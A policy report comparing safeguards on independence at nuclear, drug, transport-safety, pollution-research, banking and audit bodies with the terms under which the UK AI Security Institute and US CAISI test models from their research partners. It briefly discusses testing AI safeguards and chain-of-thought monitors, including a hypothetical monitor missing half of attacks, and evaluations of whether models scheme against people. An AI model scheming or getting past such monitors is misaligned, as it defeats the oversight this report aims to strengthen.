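The memorandum has some weaknesses. It isn't legally binding, and under its own terms, words such as "shall" create no enforceable obligation. Meetings are generally closed to the public if they cover company secrets or unverified results. The two sides study a subject together only if both are interested in it, though the NRC can study other subjects on its own.

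Data and conclusions can also be hard to separate. Under the annex on new reactor fuels, NRC staff plan to join expert panels sponsored by EPRI, which will discuss what to measure when judging the fuels' performance and how the NRC is preparing to license them. EPRI also helps power companies make decisions about the same licences. If the panels overlooked one way a fuel could fail, the NRC might analyse the data independently and still miss it. AISI takes a similar risk when it develops evaluation methods with Microsoft.

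There is little evidence on how well the rule works. NRC (1997) listed independence and public perception among the things to consider before any cooperative research, so the commission was aware of the problem from the beginning. The repeated renewals show that both sides find the agreement useful, but they might find it useful even if it made the NRC more lenient. In 2005 the two sides published a joint handbook on estimating the risk of fires at nuclear plants, and people in the industry later complained that its methods exaggerated the danger. Those complaints are slight evidence that joint work doesn't make the NRC lenient, but companies often complain about regulators, including lenient ones.

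### Advising on a drug trial and then judging the drug

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses new medicines and recommends whether the European Commission should allow their sale across the EU. It also advises companies on how to design their trials, long before they apply. Companies have received this advice on about two-thirds of the medicines they submit for approval. They pay fees for both services, and such fees provide most of the agency's income.

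The advice comes from a working party of 24 experts. Two of them, called coordinators, lead the work on each request and draft a report with their teams. The agency's main scientific committee then adopts the final advice, which binds neither the company nor the agency. When the company later applies for approval, the committee appoints two of its members as rapporteurs. Each assesses the evidence with a team and writes a report. The whole committee then discusses the drug and votes. If the company objects to a negative opinion, it can ask for a second examination, and the committee must appoint a different lead rapporteur for it.

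EMA already used different employees for advice and assessment. The problem was that an outside expert could be a coordinator for a drug and later a rapporteur for it. The European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, opened an inquiry into this on her own initiative in July 2017. Her *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR*, from July 2019, gives the agency's figures. In about 10% of the assessments in 2017 and 2018, one of the two rapporteurs had been a coordinator for the same drug. In one case each year, both had.

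The agency argued that some fields have very few qualified experts, and that patients could suffer if it excluded any of them. Nearly all the national medicines authorities that responded to the inquiry agreed, as did the industry. They added that using the same experts made the assessment more consistent, and that large committees made the decisions anyway. The national authorities had their own interest in this, since they supply many of the experts.

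Academics and campaign groups replied that an expert might feel bound by her earlier advice, even if the evidence had changed, because changing her mind could hurt her reputation. This is another example of the self-review threat. The Ombudsman largely agreed. She accepted that the committee sometimes overruled its rapporteurs, but pointed out that whoever drafts the report can strongly influence the debate. She also thought people would naturally be reluctant to go back on specific advice.

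EMA also defended its advice with figures on approvals. Of the companies that followed the advice, 15% failed to get approval, compared with 25% of all applicants. The agency says this is because the advice led to better trials, which is quite likely. But careful companies may be both more willing to follow advice and better at developing drugs. Assessors might also be kinder to a trial that their colleagues helped design. The figures fit all three explanations, so we can't tell from them whether the double role is harmless. AISI would have the same difficulty if its partners' safeguards did better in its tests than other companies' safeguards.

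The Ombudsman didn't find that any particular assessment was biased, and she closed the inquiry with suggestions:

- EMA should separate advisers from assessors "to the greatest extent possible".
- The committee should consider an expert's earlier role in advising on a drug before appointing her as its rapporteur.
- At least one of the two rapporteurs should have had no prominent part in the advice.
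- If EMA has to make an exception to the separation, it should publish its reasons.
- EMA should publish a detailed log of its contacts with the company before the application, including the experts' names.

EMA first said the recommendations fitted its existing efforts to be more transparent, and it defended early advice as a way to protect patients from badly designed trials. In November 2019 it agreed to log its advice and publish the log once the medicine was on the market. It also agreed that, as far as possible, experts who had been prominent in advising a company would not draft the assessment. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman inquiry strengthens transparency and objectivity of EMA's assessment of new medicines* (2019) announced these changes but didn't mention the suggestion that one rapporteur should always be new to the drug.

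That suggestion would have been stricter than EMA's promise, which applies only "as far as possible". Experts are scarcest in fields such as rare diseases, so the agency may make most of its exceptions where few people could spot a colleague's mistake. The log appears too late to affect the decision it describes, but it lets outsiders see how often the same people appear on both sides. Previously, they could learn this only if EMA chose to tell them. A fall in the 10% figure would show that the agency was keeping its promise, but not that its assessments had become more accurate.

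### Manufacturers at the crash site

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and the most serious accidents on railways, roads, pipelines and water. Like AISI, it can't regulate anyone, but the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that its recommendations carry great weight with government, industry and the public. It has about 400 employees for some 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, so it asks the companies involved to help. A company that helps becomes a "party" to the investigation. After an airliner crash, the parties usually include the airline, the aircraft's manufacturer and the pilots' union.

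The investigator in charge chooses the parties. In aviation, only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and aircraft, has a right to take part. Each party sends technical staff to groups that study subjects such as the engines or the flight controls. An NTSB employee leads each group. The rules bar lawyers, insurers' representatives and, where practicable, anyone with direct involvement in the accident.

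All members of a group sign its notes. If the group can't settle a member's objection, she writes it on the notes. Every company participant must sign the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, under which parties may not withhold relevant information. Participants also may not pass what they learn to colleagues outside the investigation without permission. This restriction normally ends once the fact-finding is complete, so it keeps the facts from a manufacturer's lawyers only temporarily, and the company may later use them in court. The investigator in charge can also release facts earlier if the company needs them to fix a dangerous fault.

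According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the parties then check the factual reports for accuracy but have no part in the analysis or in writing the final report. They can submit their own theory of the cause, which goes into a public file. The board's members discuss the staff's report at a public meeting, where the parties may not speak to them, and decide the probable cause by majority vote. Members can also publish dissenting opinions, according to slides from a National Academies meeting.

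The investigation of USAir Flight 427 shows how this can work. The Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing all 132 people on board. Boeing was a party to the investigation and suggested in its submission that the pilots might have used the rudder wrongly. The airline and the pilots' union blamed the plane. In 1999 the board concluded that the rudder had most likely moved the opposite way to the pilots' command because a valve had jammed, and Boeing later redesigned the system. Boeing's engineers had helped with the investigation for more than four years, but the board did not reach the conclusion their company preferred.

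The parties in that case wanted different answers, so each had a reason to look for flaws in the others' arguments. AISI usually deals with one developer at a time, and no other participant has access to the model or an interest in showing that it is dangerous.

The NTSB also enforces its rules. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash involving the company's Autopilot system for releasing information about the crash. Tesla said it had decided to leave. The board continued the investigation, and in 2020 it criticised both the driver's inattention and Autopilot's weak checks on whether drivers were paying attention. In 2024 it punished Boeing for telling reporters unpublished details about a panel that had blown off a 737 in flight. Boeing remained a party to the investigation but lost access to the information it produced.

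These threats are credible because the board has other ways of getting what it needs. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), it can subpoena evidence and witnesses, with enforcement by a court if necessary, and it alone decides how to test the wreckage. A company that loses its status as a party still has to hand over evidence but can no longer follow the investigation from inside.

Critics have long complained about the party system. Salon (1999) pointed out that the companies with the most to lose financially from a crash were helping to find its cause. The victims' families, who might sue those companies, can't send their own experts. Investigators may also miss information because they don't know to ask for it. The duty to disclose everything relevant is supposed to prevent this, but it is hard to enforce when only the company knows the information exists.

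The board's chairman, Jim Hall, asked the research organisation RAND to study the problem. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) concluded that the system worked well in most circumstances, despite "inherent conflicts of interest" that could damage an investigation or appear to damage it. The researchers were at least as worried about the NTSB's own weaknesses, including poor training, equipment and facilities. They recommended strengthening the system rather than abolishing it, and suggested letting people outside it, such as claimants, ask the board to reconsider a finding when a lawsuit brought out new evidence.

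The NTSB's lack of resources matters because its independent analysis is only as good as the staff who do it. If Boeing's engineers understand a valve and the board's don't, the board may still depend on Boeing's explanation even when it writes its report alone. AISI is in a better position than the NTSB was in 2000, since it has scientists who can do the same kind of research as the developers, and joint research helps them maintain that ability.

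### An institute between the regulator and the carmakers

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), by contrast, keeps both the regulator and the industry away from the research. It is a non-profit in Boston that studies the health effects of air pollution. The EPA and vehicle manufacturers set it up in 1980, when they needed facts about exhaust fumes but didn't trust each other's science. They have usually each provided about half of its core funding.

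Neither sponsor runs the institute. It has an independent board, whose first chairman was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor President Nixon had fired. A research committee of outside scientists chooses the studies, and university researchers do most of the work. A separate review committee, which has no role in choosing or overseeing the studies, reviews the results and writes a commentary. HEI publishes each study with its commentary, regardless of which sponsor the result favors, so readers can see any disagreement between the reviewers and the researchers. HEI doesn't recommend regulations, so the EPA has to decide for itself what limits to set.

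HEI's best-known test came from Harvard's Six Cities study, which compared death rates in American cities with different levels of pollution. In 1993 the study reported that the death rate was about 26% higher in the dirtiest city than in the cleanest, after allowing for smoking and other differences. The EPA relied partly on this work when it set stricter limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups demanded the original data, but the researchers had promised their subjects confidentiality, so Harvard asked HEI to organise an independent check. HEI chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, and in 2000 the team reported almost the same figure.

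This result was unwelcome to many companies but suited HEI's other main sponsor, the EPA. In 2002, scientists at Johns Hopkins University found that a setting in their statistical software had inflated the results of a large study that HEI had funded. Correcting the setting cut their estimate of the effect of particles on daily deaths by at least a third. HEI had the corrected results reviewed and published them the next year, even though the EPA was then reviewing its limits and a larger effect would have made stricter limits easier to justify. These two cases are reasonable evidence that HEI's rules let it publish results that either sponsor might dislike.

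The rules still leave sponsors some influence over which questions HEI studies, because it consults them when it plans its research for the coming years. HEI could also be in trouble if either sponsor stopped paying, which might make its managers cautious. In 1999 one of its expert panels concluded that studies of railway workers were of little use for estimating how much cancer diesel fumes caused at ordinary exposures. That conclusion suited engine makers, but it may also have been correct. HEI then funded work on better data, and in 2015 another panel judged that newer studies of miners and lorry drivers could support such estimates.

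Nothing in AI testing closely resembles HEI. The Alignment Project also combines public money with money from developers, but AISI itself directs the fund. An AI version of HEI would probably need several developers to contribute, so that no single company could threaten to close it. It would suit general research, such as studying whether chains of thought reliably indicate what a model will do, but would be less useful for testing a secret model in the three weeks before its release.

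### How AISI's and CAISI's terms compare

The table lists the main safeguards in the four arrangements and shows whether the two AI testers' published terms include them. These terms are the British government's memoranda with developers and the public summaries of the research agreements for AISI, and the announcements of its agreements for CAISI. The table also refers to NIST's standard research contract, which CAISI's agreements with the big developers may not follow.

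| Safeguard | Who uses it | AISI's published terms | CAISI's published terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners share data but draw conclusions separately | NRC, NTSB | No | No |
| Different people do the joint work and the assessment | EMA, as far as possible | No | No, though NIST's separate AI Consortium excludes product testing |
| The company must disclose everything relevant | NTSB | No, but Google DeepMind promises to share more technical information | No |
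| The company's own conclusions go on the public record | NTSB | No | No |
| The partners have a procedure for disagreements about the work | NRC, NTSB | No | No |
| The public can see a log of contacts with the company | EMA, after approval | No | No |
| Results come out whether or not they suit the funders | HEI | Partly: joint publications, but no rule for unwelcome results | No, though NIST's standard contract lets a partner object only to protect secrets and inventions |
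| Independent committees choose and review the research | HEI | No | No |

So neither AISI's nor CAISI's published terms contain any of these safeguards in full. If CAISI's agreements follow the standard contract, they protect publication better than any terms AISI has published. Both institutes may also have stricter unpublished rules.

AISI could copy several of these safeguards without new powers. The NRC's rule against joint conclusions is only a few sentences in a non-binding memorandum, similar to those the British government signs with AI companies. AISI and Google DeepMind could adopt it for any result that bears on the safety of a particular product, and still write joint papers on general questions. EMA's log would also be easy to copy, with some details left out for security.

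The NTSB's disclosure rule would be much harder to copy. When the NTSB expels a company from an investigation for hiding something, the company loses access to it, but the board can still subpoena the company. If AISI ended its work with a developer for the same reason, it would probably lose access to the developer's unreleased models.

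## Would separating the testers from the researchers be enough?

AISI could keep its joint research but stop the scientists who do it from testing their partner's models. A weak version of this rule would affect one scientist during one test, while the strongest would split AISI into two institutes. The table lists five degrees of separation, using the GAO's names for the threats to independence.

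| Separation | Threats it mostly removes | Threats it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recusal: a scientist stands aside from one test | Her own self-interest and self-review | Her colleagues' familiarity with her and the company; the institute's own interests | Her expertise on that test |
| Cooling-off period: she can't test the company's models for a set time after working with it | The same, plus some of her familiarity with the company | Hopes of a future job there; the institute's own interests | The institute loses her expertise for longer |
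| Information barrier: separate teams, with limits on contact | Self-review, and the extra familiarity that joint work brings | Pressure from shared managers; the institute's own interests | Specialists on both sides, and slower learning |
| Separate reporting lines: each team has its own head and budget | Undue influence from managers who run the partnership | Structural pressure from the parent ministry; the need for access | More managers, and disputes between them |
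| Separate bodies | The tester's own interest in the partnership | The need for access; familiarity from repeated tests; pressure from ministers; staff's convictions | Setting up a second body, and the loss of shared knowledge |

### Rules for individual staff

The most detailed public rules about anyone at AISI concern its chair, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. When he took charge of AISI's predecessor in June 2023, he had shares in Anthropic and three other companies within its scope. According to DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he sold his shares in three of the four, including Anthropic, at their June 2023 value, so he gained nothing from later events. He arranged to make no personal profit from the fourth, Stability AI. He also agreed not to share confidential information with his outside interests and to recuse himself from procurement decisions about companies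 he had a stake in. He remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm, but agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies within AISI's scope.

These rules deal thoroughly with financial interests, but a scientist can't sell her interest in joint research. If an AISI scientist has spent a year on a paper with Google DeepMind, she has to give up either the paper or the test. Giving up the test does little harm if a colleague can replace her, but that colleague may not want to report that the scientist's monitor failed.

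American law requires a cooling-off period for auditors. An accounting firm may not audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. AISI could apply similar rules to people moving in either direction between it and AI developers. It has recruited several leaders from developers. According to AISI, Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, its research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Their experience is a large part of why AISI can test advanced models well, so a long ban on hiring such people would be a mistake. Keeping new recruits away from their former employer's models for a year would be more reasonable.

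Moves in the other direction may be harder to deal with, because a tester can favour a company long before she applies for a job there. Serafeim and Wu (2017) studied financial analysts who forecast banks' profits. Their first forecast of the year was relatively optimistic for banks that might one day employ them, and their last was relatively pessimistic, which would help those banks beat expectations. Forecasts for unlikely employers didn't show this pattern. The more biased analysts were also more likely to move to a more prestigious bank.

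An information barrier wouldn't stop an AISI tester from hoping to work for Google DeepMind, even if she took no part in the joint research. AISI could make its testers wait six months before joining a company whose model they had tested. But this would make AISI jobs less attractive, and AISI already pays less than the companies do.

The EU's AI Act is stricter about the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. Panel members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, including those whose products they aren't discussing. They may not take instructions from anyone, and they must publish a declaration of interests. An AISI scientist with a Google DeepMind project would probably struggle to qualify. But AISI can't simply copy this condition, because it needs full-time staff who can test models, and many of the best candidates have worked with developers.

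### What the institutes publish about their own staff

AISI doesn't appear to have published a rule on whether scientists may test a model while writing a paper with its developer. It also doesn't appear to have published a cooling-off period for its testers or a list of the interests they must declare. The registers DSIT (2024) published cover board and committee members and people ministers appoint directly, so the public can read about Hogarth's shares but not about the interests of a scientist who leads a test.

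General civil service rules still apply to AISI's staff. Officials must declare conflicts of interest, and some need permission to take an outside job after they leave. AISI may also have stricter internal rules. But AISI's public *Expression of Interest* describes a Red Team that researches weaknesses in AI systems, tests for them and shares the findings with companies. This research need not be joint work with a developer, but separating research from testing would mean splitting the team.

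Another British public body, the science funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), is more open and publishes its policy on interests. UKRI's *Conflicts of interests* requires senior leaders and people involved in decisions to declare their interests, and people in some higher-risk roles must file a declaration even if they have nothing to declare. AISI could ask the same of everyone who works on a test.

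The American centre's staff are subject to the ethics laws for federal employees, which generally bar officials from matters in which they, or a company they are negotiating a job with, have a financial interest. Officials who recently worked for a company may also need permission to work on matters involving it. These rules would cover a tester who had just left OpenAI, but it is less clear whether they cover one who is writing a paper with OpenAI's scientists. The centre doesn't appear to have published any additional rule about joint research, even though its agreements with developers combine testing with research.

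### Rules for inspectors and laboratories

Inspection bodies can be accredited under an international standard, ISO/IEC 17020. CEN's *FprEN ISO/IEC 17020* (2026), a draft of the 2026 edition, requires an inspection body to keep watching for threats to its impartiality, including those from its staff's relationships. The body must eliminate any threat it finds, or reduce it enough to protect its impartiality, and show how. It also may not pay inspectors in a way that influences their results.

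The draft defines impartiality as objectivity and treats independence separately. "Type A" bodies must meet the stricter independence conditions, but all inspection bodies must be equally impartial. A factory's own inspectors can therefore meet the standard if they can show their position doesn't affect their judgment. A body can also be Type A for some inspections and not for others.

European Accreditation, an association of national accreditation bodies, concluded that under the 2012 edition a government inspection body can be Type A if neither it nor its staff design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the things it inspects. AISI might fail this condition if it helped Google DeepMind design a monitor and then inspected that monitor. It might also fail because its parent department, the Cabinet Office, will presumably buy and use some of the systems AISI tests.

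The related standard for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, also requires laboratories to look for risks to their impartiality and show how they deal with those risks. It has no equivalent of Type A, so a manufacturer's own laboratory can qualify. AISI doesn't have to follow either standard, and a laboratory standard would need adapting for models that change every few months. But it would be useful now for AISI to show how it manages each risk to its impartiality. It could do this without ending any partnership, by writing down who works on what and what it does when testing and research overlap.

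### What happened at the investment banks

The best evidence on information barriers comes from investment banks. A bank's analysts tell investors whether to buy or sell a company's shares, while its bankers may earn fees from the same company, for example by selling its new shares. During the dot-com boom, 12 banks published biased research to win favour with the bankers' clients. In a 2003 settlement with regulators, the banks paid fines and had to separate the two kinds of work. New rules for the whole industry were also meant to separate them.

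Larocque (2017), in *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*, describes a study she and two colleagues did of recommendations from 1998 to 2009. They compared each recommendation with the median from all analysts covering the same shares. Before the settlement, analysts rated companies that did business with their bank too favourably. Afterwards, this bias fell by as much as 81% at the 12 banks, and it had disappeared by the end of the study. Until then, the remaining bias seemed to come from analysts the banks had employed before the settlement, while newer analysts showed none.

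Strong bias persisted among both old and new analysts at large banks outside the settlement, even though the industry's new rules applied to those banks too. Formal separation seems to have done little by itself. Larocque and her colleagues think the investigation and punishment made the 12 banks expect worse consequences from biased research. That is plausible, but the 12 banks also had stricter barriers, including a requirement that a chaperone be present whenever analysts and bankers communicated. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of the chaperones from that of the punishment.

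Other evidence suggests that separation reduces praise more than it encourages criticism. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, by Wang and Kadan, reports that after the new rules, a bank's role in selling a company's shares no longer affected how likely its analysts were to issue an optimistic recommendation. But analysts at banks with such a role were still more reluctant than others to be pessimistic. The published version (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) adds that optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative. If AISI's testers behaved like these analysts, a barrier might stop them from exaggerating the strengths of a partner's safeguards but leave them slow to report a failure.

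The barriers don't explain the whole change in recommendations. Barber, Trueman and colleagues (2006), in *Buys, holds, and sells*, found that the share of "buy" recommendations had been falling since mid-2000, about three years before the settlement. They attributed part of the fall to a rule that made firms disclose how many of their ratings were positive. This matters less for Larocque's result, because she compared analysts rating the same shares at the same time.

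In December 2025 the SEC agreed to end the settlement's remaining restrictions (SEC, *Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025), and a court later approved this. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected to losing the chaperones. Robert Cook runs FINRA, whose rules now cover the industry. He replied in *Time to Move On* that in 2014 analysts at several banks in the settlement, and one at a bank outside the settlement, had broken the rules on soliciting business during one share offering. This shows that chaperones can fail, but not that they are useless. Cook was also defending his own organisation's rules. FINRA's present rule dates from 2015, so Larocque's study doesn't show how well it works.

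AISI could easily copy parts of that rule, which bars bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay. It could stop scientists in a partnership from reading draft reports on the partner's models or deciding on the testers' promotions. But Larocque's evidence suggests that a rule nobody enforces would achieve little. No regulator fines AISI for a lenient report, so AISI would have to record breaches and act on them itself.

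### A barrier in an institute of 100 people

Large banks can employ separate specialists for research and banking. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and lists seven examples of its research areas, including hacking, safeguards and human influence. Splitting 100 people equally among those seven areas would put about 14 in each.

Suppose four of the 14 people who study safeguards are experts on monitoring chains of thought. Each year a different one works with Google DeepMind, and AISI then bars her from testing the company's models for two years. From the third year on, only one of the four can test Gemini, because one is working with the company and two are still barred. If the remaining expert falls ill or takes another job, AISI has to test Gemini's monitor without any of the four.

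A one-year wait would leave two experts available. AISI could instead keep the same person on the partnership throughout, which would leave three experts available, but she would grow closer to the company. Or it could limit someone who works with Google DeepMind to testing other companies' models. But she might be too hard on those rivals, and they might not want to show her their secrets.

Replacing an expert who has ties to the company can weaken a test more than her bias would. Suppose an expert without ties would find a serious weakness in the monitor 60% of the time, and a competent generalist 30% of the time. An expert who has worked with the company tries a little less hard and finds it 50% of the time. With these invented numbers, replacing her with the generalist makes the test worse. Replacing her would help only if her ties cut her chance of finding the weakness by more than half.

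AISI could instead use both people. The expert would suggest attacks and explain how the monitor works, while the generalist would run the test, decide when to stop and write the report. If they missed weaknesses independently, the chance that both would miss this one would be 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%, so they would find it 65% of the time. The real detection rate would probably be lower, because the generalist would pick up some of the expert's blind spots. This arrangement resembles the European Ombudsman's suggestion that at least one lead assessor be new to the drug.

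The barrier could also block information mainly in one direction. Joint researchers could send testers written notes about a system's weaknesses, but testers wouldn't send back draft results or unpublished test questions. AISI would keep most of its technical knowledge, and the developer would be less likely to learn the questions in advance.

### One director, one ministry

Suppose AISI has completely separated its testers from the staff who do the joint research, and the testers find that the monitor in a new Gemini model misses half of the attacks. They describe the failure accurately. Their report then goes to AISI's director, who is also responsible for the partnership and knows that a joint paper praising the monitor is due next month. He could delay the report by asking for more checks.

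Separating the testers from the researchers would have protected the test, but not the decision about when to publish the results. AISI as a whole would still have an interest in the partnership succeeding. The GAO likewise treats an audit organisation as one body. The testers would also know about the partnership from AISI's announcements, and they might guess what their director hoped to read.

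Separate reporting lines would solve part of this problem. The head of testing could have her own budget, appoint her own staff and decide what to publish, subject to security checks. She would answer to someone with no responsibility for research partnerships. The drawbacks would be moderate. She and the head of research might compete for the same specialists, and someone would have to settle their disputes.

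In Britain the two reporting lines would still meet at the Cabinet Office, which is responsible for both AISI and the government's strategy to use AI for growth. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, a role that included work on economic growth. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister credits her with setting up AI Growth Zones, the data-centre areas that OpenAI had discussed joining. She had earlier led OpenAI's governance team.

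Nothing suggests that she influenced a test, and a prime minister benefits from an adviser who understands AISI's findings. She has since become AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, so she still works for AISI while advising the government. Separating AISI's testers from its researchers would not change that.

### Two institutes

American law requires more of auditors than an internal barrier. Under section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a firm that audits a public company may not also keep the company's books, design its financial information systems, value its assets, manage its staff or provide certain other services. The ban applies even if different employees do the two jobs. The company can buy the banned services from another accounting firm. Its auditor may still provide some other services, such as tax advice, if the company's audit committee approves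 them in advance.

AISI could adopt a similarly limited ban. It would continue its labour market research with Google DeepMind and its testing of Gemini, but another body would test any safeguard AISI had helped to design. CAISSI or another country's institute might do this if it had the skills and the company's permission. This would remove the worst form of self-review without splitting AISI. The case for a wider ban is weaker, since Kinney and colleagues found little evidence that the services Congress worried about most had led to faulty accounts.

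A full split would give testing and joint research to separate institutes, so the testers would have no partnership to protect. But evidence from finance doesn't suggest that independent bodies do better work in every respect. According to UC Davis' *Independents Outperformed Banks on Stock Advice, Study Says*, "buy" recommendations from firms without investment-banking business beat the banks' by about 8 percentage points a year between 1996 and mid-2003. The banks' "hold" and "sell" recommendations beat the independent firms' by 4 points. The banks' analysts had reasons to avoid negative advice, so they may have given it only when they had strong grounds. AISI's criticism of a partner might deserve extra weight for the same reason.

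A split would also be disruptive. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports an estimate by the Institute for Government, a think tank, that a new government department costs at least £15 million upfront, plus more in lost productivity. That is nearly a quarter of the £66 million AISI has given as its annual budget, though a small testing institute should cost much less to set up than a department. Hogarth warned after the July 2026 reorganisation that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. If a few specialists left during a split, the testing institute might lose more accuracy than it gained from independence.

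The new institute would still need companies' consent to test unreleased models, and it would have nothing but the tests to offer them in return. A minister who wanted Google's investment could also still ask the institute's director to wait.

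## What would publication and outside checks add?

Even with separate teams, AISI's director could quietly withhold a report that embarrassed a research partner. This would be harder if AISI had promised in advance to publish the report, or if someone outside the institute could repeat the test.

AISI could make several specific promises, each exposing a different kind of bias. A general promise to be transparent would achieve little, because a tester can publish a lot and still leave out the awkward parts.

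### What to publish

AISI could start by publishing the full text of its research memorandum with Google DeepMind. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers typically give outsiders access under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The text would show whether Google DeepMind has this kind of influence over the joint work, though it wouldn't reveal informal favours. If the two sides knew the text would be published, they might also leave out any clause that let the company block a paper, because it would be hard to defend in public.

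Fixing the test plan in advance would expose testers who stopped early or changed the comparison group after seeing a partner's results. Such choices can affect results a lot. When the research organisation Epoch AI changed only the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, in a programming test, GPT-5's score moved by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. A tester who tried three scaffolds and reported only the lowest score could make a model look much less capable than it is.

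AISI's reviewers already approve its plans before testing starts, but outsiders can't compare a plan with the finished report. AISI could lodge each plan with an outside body beforehand and publish it with the results, leaving out secret test questions. Staff would still have to adapt their prompts to each model, so the plan should say how much time and computing they may use, and the report should list any departures from it. AISI has asked for similar discipline from others. In a July 2025 report, it criticised many tests of whether models scheme against people for lacking hypotheses and control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*

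AISI should also commit to publishing before it has the results. It could promise a summary within 60 days of a model's release, whatever the test found, and list the few reasons that would justify a delay. Managers could still hold back a bad result about a partner, but they would have to give one of those reasons, and outsiders could check whether they gave them more often for partners than for other companies.

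A developer should see a draft, because it may spot a mistake. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, would also allow temporary redactions to protect security, public safety, privacy, customers' information and critical intellectual property. Critical intellectual property could cover much of what is interesting about an unreleased model, so AISI would do better to accept only changes that protect security or correct factual errors. It could also publish a list of the changes the company asked for and what it did about each, so that readers could see whether it had softened a sentence at Google's request.

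Naming the models would let readers see whether AISI treats partners and other developers alike, and let other scientists test the same models and compare results. Outsiders can't do either when AISI reports that one unnamed model's safeguards took 40 times as much effort to break as another's.

But even if AISI named every model in its published reports, readers would not learn about the reports it never published. AISI would also need to publish a log of all its evaluations, giving the developer, the date, the type of risk and any reason for not publishing. It might release the log after a six-month delay to protect unreleased products. If the log showed that AISI had tested five Gemini models and published nothing about any of them, an MP could ask why. There might be a good answer, since the log would not show whether the missing reports were unfavourable.

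### When a finding is too dangerous to publish

Publishing some of AISI's findings in full could help people who want to do harm, for example if they described how a model helped someone make a pathogen. According to AISI, Canada's AI safety institute has argued for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and methods, combined with "selective disclosure" of dangerous details such as biological datasets and ways to get past a safeguard. The international network both institutes belong to still considers what to share an open question.

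If a company can fix a flaw, AISI can delay publication until the fix is ready, as security researchers commonly do with ordinary software. AISI should set a deadline, or the company could keep the finding secret by never finishing the fix. If a dangerous ability will remain, a summary may be enough. For example, AISI could tell the public that the model helped novices complete more of a procedure than internet access did, which is important to know, without publishing the instructions.

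A few findings may be too sensitive to publish even in summary. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Britain has no AI regulator to receive the full report, but Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee already examines secret work by the intelligence agencies, and the National Audit Office audits government departments on Parliament's behalf. Either could read a random sample of AISI's unpublished reports, including earlier drafts, and tell the public whether AISI had treated its partners more gently. They would probably have to hire AI specialists to do this well. They would also need to see the log, since AISI could otherwise choose which reports to show them.

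*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), a European proposal, would have a new body audit the methods and results of AI evaluations, including those by companies, private evaluators and the EU's own AI Office. Most proposals for checking evaluators cover only private ones.

### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 for private evaluators. Conrad Stosz, of the non-profit research group Transluce, and colleagues wrote it in 2025. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) gives the standard's full title as "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations".

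Much of AEF-1 concerns whether evaluators can do their work properly. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), it calls for enough computing power and time, and freedom to ask the model any question, ideally with access to its internal workings. Evaluators must also control the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. The developer may not have organisational or financial control over them. They must clearly disclose relevant conflicts of interest, and a checklist covers matters such as shares in AI companies and staff who also work for one.

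The standard is voluntary, but its use has already given the public information it would not otherwise have had. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, used the checklist when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio disclosed it got only four of the five business days OpenAI had agreed to. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to AEF-1. Readers of SecureBio's results can therefore take into account that the test was rushed. AISI could publish the same information about its own tests.

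It is less clear whether AEF-1 was meant for a body like AISI. The standard is for "third party" evaluations, and AISI is separate from the developers. But in the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, the AI researcher Shayne Longpre classed AISI as a "second party", along with the outside experts OpenAI recruits to attack its models. AISI could still adopt the standard, and would easily meet the condition on control because no developer owns it or pays for its tests. But that condition covers only pressure from developers, not pressure from ministers.

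AEF-1 would not stop AISI from doing joint research either. A joint paper with Google DeepMind is a potential conflict of interest when AISI tests Gemini, so the general duty of disclosure should cover it. The checklist's question about employment would not cover it, because the scientist works only for AISI. The forum's letter is stricter in one respect. It says evaluators inside a company should have no "other significant commercial business" with it. A research partnership without payment would probably meet that requirement too.

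The consulting firm Accenture might not be an independent check on Anthropic. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its first evaluators with employee-like access would come from Accenture. NPR reported that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies, and that neither firm addressed the potential conflict of interest in its press release.

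### Are the outside evaluators independent?

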